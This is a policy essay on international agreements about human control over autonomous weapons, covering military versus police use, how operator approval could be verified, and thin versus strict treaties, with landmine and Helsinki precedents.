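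Regime type does not help explain which side governments took. China and Egypt took the same view as Ireland, and four democracies supported the United States. Governments on the same side did not necessarily share the same reasons. Egypt has voiced a moral objection to automated killing, while China's definition of unacceptable weapons suggests that China mainly wants an officer to be able to stop the machine.

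In return, Ireland and Norway got the sentence that requires human beings to exercise judgement. But the judgement is about measures such as limiting a drone to a certain area for a certain time, or making it stop if civilians appear. An officer can meet this requirement by setting sensible limits before the drone has found anybody. Türkiye similarly stated that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised beforehand.

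Whether this is enough depends on what the control is for. If it is meant to prevent unlawful deaths, good limits on area and time may be enough, and a sufficiently accurate machine may need fewer of them. Russia has taken this reasoning further, with its delegate telling the September meeting that autonomous weapons offer big advantages for compliance with the laws of war and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The Holy See holds that control is meant to ensure that someone with a conscience decides whether a person is killed, and that no limit on area or time can replace that.

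### From the front line to the square

If both sides accepted a treaty that banned autonomous weapons from killing people in war, the governor with thirty thousand protesters in his square would ask his lawyers whether he could still use his drones against them.

They would probably tell him that the treaty does not apply. The weapons convention originally covered wars between states. In 2001 its members extended it to civil wars, for states that accept the amendment, but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The Geneva experts tied their text to the law of armed conflict, Trump and Xi discussed military decisions, and Biden and Xi discussed nuclear weapons. Of the four agreements, only UNESCO's clearly covers what a government does to its own citizens. It also states that AI should not be used for mass surveillance. China accepted that sentence four years after police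 in Xinjiang began detaining people their software had flagged, so a government's acceptance of the text gives the protesters little assurance.

Democracies as well as autocracies sometimes apply different rules to soldiers and police. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans tear gas as a method of warfare but permits police to use it against rioters. One reason for the wartime ban was that an army attacked with tear gas may mistake it for a lethal weapon and respond with nerve agents, a danger that does not arise when police use it on a crowd. Whether a ban on autonomous killing should also bind the police therefore depends on why states adopted it. The table applies five grounds for a ban to three cases: a drone used in war, the same drone used in domestic policing, and an officer who approves whatever the software proposes.

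| Why AI should not decide | Recallable drone that picks its own targets at the front | The same drone over a protest at home | Officer who approves every target unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a being with a conscience may decide to kill | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, since nobody has really judged |
| The Party must command all force | Allowed, if an officer set the profile | Allowed on the same terms | Allowed, if his superiors can punish him |
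| Soldiers must obey the laws of war | Depends on how well it tells soldiers from civilians | Outside the rule | Depends on whether the attacks are lawful |
| A false alarm could start a war | Allowed, unless it might cause escalation | Outside the rule | Forbidden where his check is meant to catch the error |
| Each person has rights against the state | Disputed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Governments could vote for a sentence about "human control over the use of force" for any of these reasons, but their different reasons would lead them to give the governor different advice.

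States could protect protesters without agreeing on their rights. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes that states outlaw both developing and using weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It warns that police may acquire such weapons once they exist. Because the ban would cover development, a government that accepted it for purely military reasons and obeyed it would also leave its governors without drones of this kind.

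The September text contains no such ban. Human Rights Watch reports that late changes also removed its references to design and development, after Russia and the United States insisted on weakening it. China's proposal exempts development too. These governments may have wanted only to keep up with their rivals, but the agreed text would let a state build machines for war that it could later use against a crowd.

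### Checking that a human decided

A drone that waits for an officer's approval before attacking can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other within minutes. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a person or a machine will decide to fire them.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check whether an operator had approved an attack without requiring states to disclose every record. A weapon system would record what the operator saw and when he approved the attack, then compute a short code from the record. An altered record would produce a different code. The state would keep the record secret but hand over the code at once. If another government later complained about an attack, inspectors could ask for the record, compute the code again and compare it with the original.

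This would catch a state that invented an approval after the event, but not an officer who approves each name in twenty seconds without reading it. A long series of twenty-second approvals would look suspicious, though. A state might also fail to record some attacks.

The September text contains little that inspectors could use. Human Rights Watch notes that references to traceability and explainability were removed from the final version, and Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

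Even governments that favoured keeping records would disagree about who should see them. A party that wants to discipline its officers needs to show the records only to their superiors. If the rule exists to enforce the laws of war, foreign inspectors or a court must have access. If a state owes reasons to those it harms, the family of a person it kills also has a claim to see the record. Lim and Akdemir found the same disagreement over the word "transparency" in courts, and it would arise again as soon as any inspection began.

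The nuclear statement partly avoids the problem. Neither Washington nor Beijing will let the other examine its command system, but each can infer that the other does not want to be destroyed because of a faulty sensor. A promise that the other side would keep anyway needs little checking, but it also adds little, except perhaps reassurance in a crisis.

### Thin rules and demanding rules

Some governments would accept whatever rule the great powers will sign. Others would write a strict treaty with those who want one and hope the rest follow. States tried both approaches to landmines within two years, which lets us compare them.

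In 1996, members of the same weapons convention tightened its rules on mines. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, and armies had to either fence off and mark minefields or use mines that self-destruct. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the United States eventually accepted these rules. Governments that found them too weak went outside the convention and signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states joined the ban, but none of those five did.

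The ban had some influence on states that did not join. The United States never joined, but it hardly used the banned mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. Russia, which also never joined, mined Ukraine heavily. The strict ban had lasted well among its members until then, but five European states that felt threatened by Russia have since left the treaty.

A thin rule can also work if it is specific. In 1995 the weapons convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The major military powers accepted the ban, and it has mostly held. States did not have to agree on why deliberately blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. It helped that armies did not value these lasers very much, whereas they value autonomous drones a great deal more.

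Campaigners think thin rules are no longer enough. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for binding rules, negotiated in one year, and accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress. A News mentions the General Assembly as another place to begin negotiations, where no single government could block them.

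The governments that agree most closely about autonomous weapons are a mixed group rather than a bloc of liberal democracies, and include Austria, Brazil and Pakistan. They could write a strict treaty together, though they might disagree about the governor's drones as much as any larger group would. Liberal democracies have written a demanding AI treaty of their own, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which the European Union, Britain and the United States have signed. It requires AI to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves out national defence.

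States can also adopt weak and strict rules together. They did so at nearly the same time for mines, and a government could accept either or both. A weak rule stated only in abstract terms would be worth avoiding. A rule forbidding drones to attack a person nobody has identified as a combatant would prevent more killing than one requiring "human control", even if far fewer governments accepted it.

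### Whether thin agreement protects repression

Critics of thin agreements think these agreements can do harm. They argue that a government gains respectability abroad by promising human control of its weapons, and that other governments then hesitate to criticize its prisons for fear of endangering the agreement. The people in those prisons, who were not consulted, suffer as a result.

At the Shenzhen summit, on the same day that Trump and Xi discussed AI, they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration pledging to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The International Criminal Court has an outstanding warrant for Putin's arrest. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) complains that the three leaders agree on little except that none of them should be accountable to anyone.

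The pledge on immunity weakens the agreement on AI. One reason for wanting a human in control is that somebody can then answer for the deaths. If no international court may try the officials who give the orders, human control still identifies who is responsible, but only the official's own government can hold them to account. That is enough for a government that wants human control for the sake of internal discipline, but anyone who agrees with Sparrow about responsibility would think that human control had lost most of its purpose.

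The 1975 Helsinki Final Act gives some support to the other side. The Soviet Union and its allies signed it mainly because it confirmed Europe's post-war borders, but it also contained human rights promises that they had no intention of keeping. Critics at the time made much the same charge, that the West was making tyranny respectable. But dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor the promises, and the Czechoslovak petition Charter 77 cited them against the government. The text did not keep many of these people out of prison, but it gave them a standard that their rulers had publicly accepted.

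The dissidents could do this because the Final Act covered how states treated their own citizens. A Chinese lawyer could, at some risk to himself, quote UNESCO's sentence about life-and-death decisions on behalf of someone in detention, but an agreement about major military actions would not help him. The danger of shielding repression therefore seems greatest for agreements that cover only war, and governments could easily reduce it by adding that the text does not justify anything a state does at home. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 already comes close to this by affirming that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

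Refusing every narrow agreement for this reason would be a mistake. A nuclear war started by a faulty program would kill prisoners and dissidents along with everyone else, and two governments do not help any prisoner by declining to rule it out.

### Cooperation across cultures

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues from Britain and China drew on similar ideas in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that misunderstanding and mistrust hinder cooperation more than real differences in values do, and that people can often agree on practical questions even when their values differ. They proposed translating important documents in both directions, holding conferences in East Asia as well as the West, and exchanging researchers and students.

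China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety alongside the United States and the European Union in November 2023. In Beijing the following March, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. None of them covered who may sentence a prisoner or kill a soldier. On military AI, China joined a general call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023 but did not endorse a more detailed blueprint in Seoul a year later. Before their Shenzhen summit, meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 led to an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But at the summit Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety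 Coordination* (2026) reports.

Misunderstanding probably explains what the public and researchers in different countries believe about each other better than it explains what happened in Geneva. The diplomats who spent days there on the order of "control" and "judgment" knew fairly well what each version would permit.

Working through cases together may be more useful than translating principles. During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops in which delegates discussed what the law required in realistic situations, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. This is close to what Sunstein's judges do, and delegates who cannot agree on what control means may still agree that a particular drone should be stopped. The scenarios covered wars between states and civil wars. A workshop on the governor and his square would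 need to invite police chiefs and judges, and some of the governments that accepted the September text would probably decline to attend.
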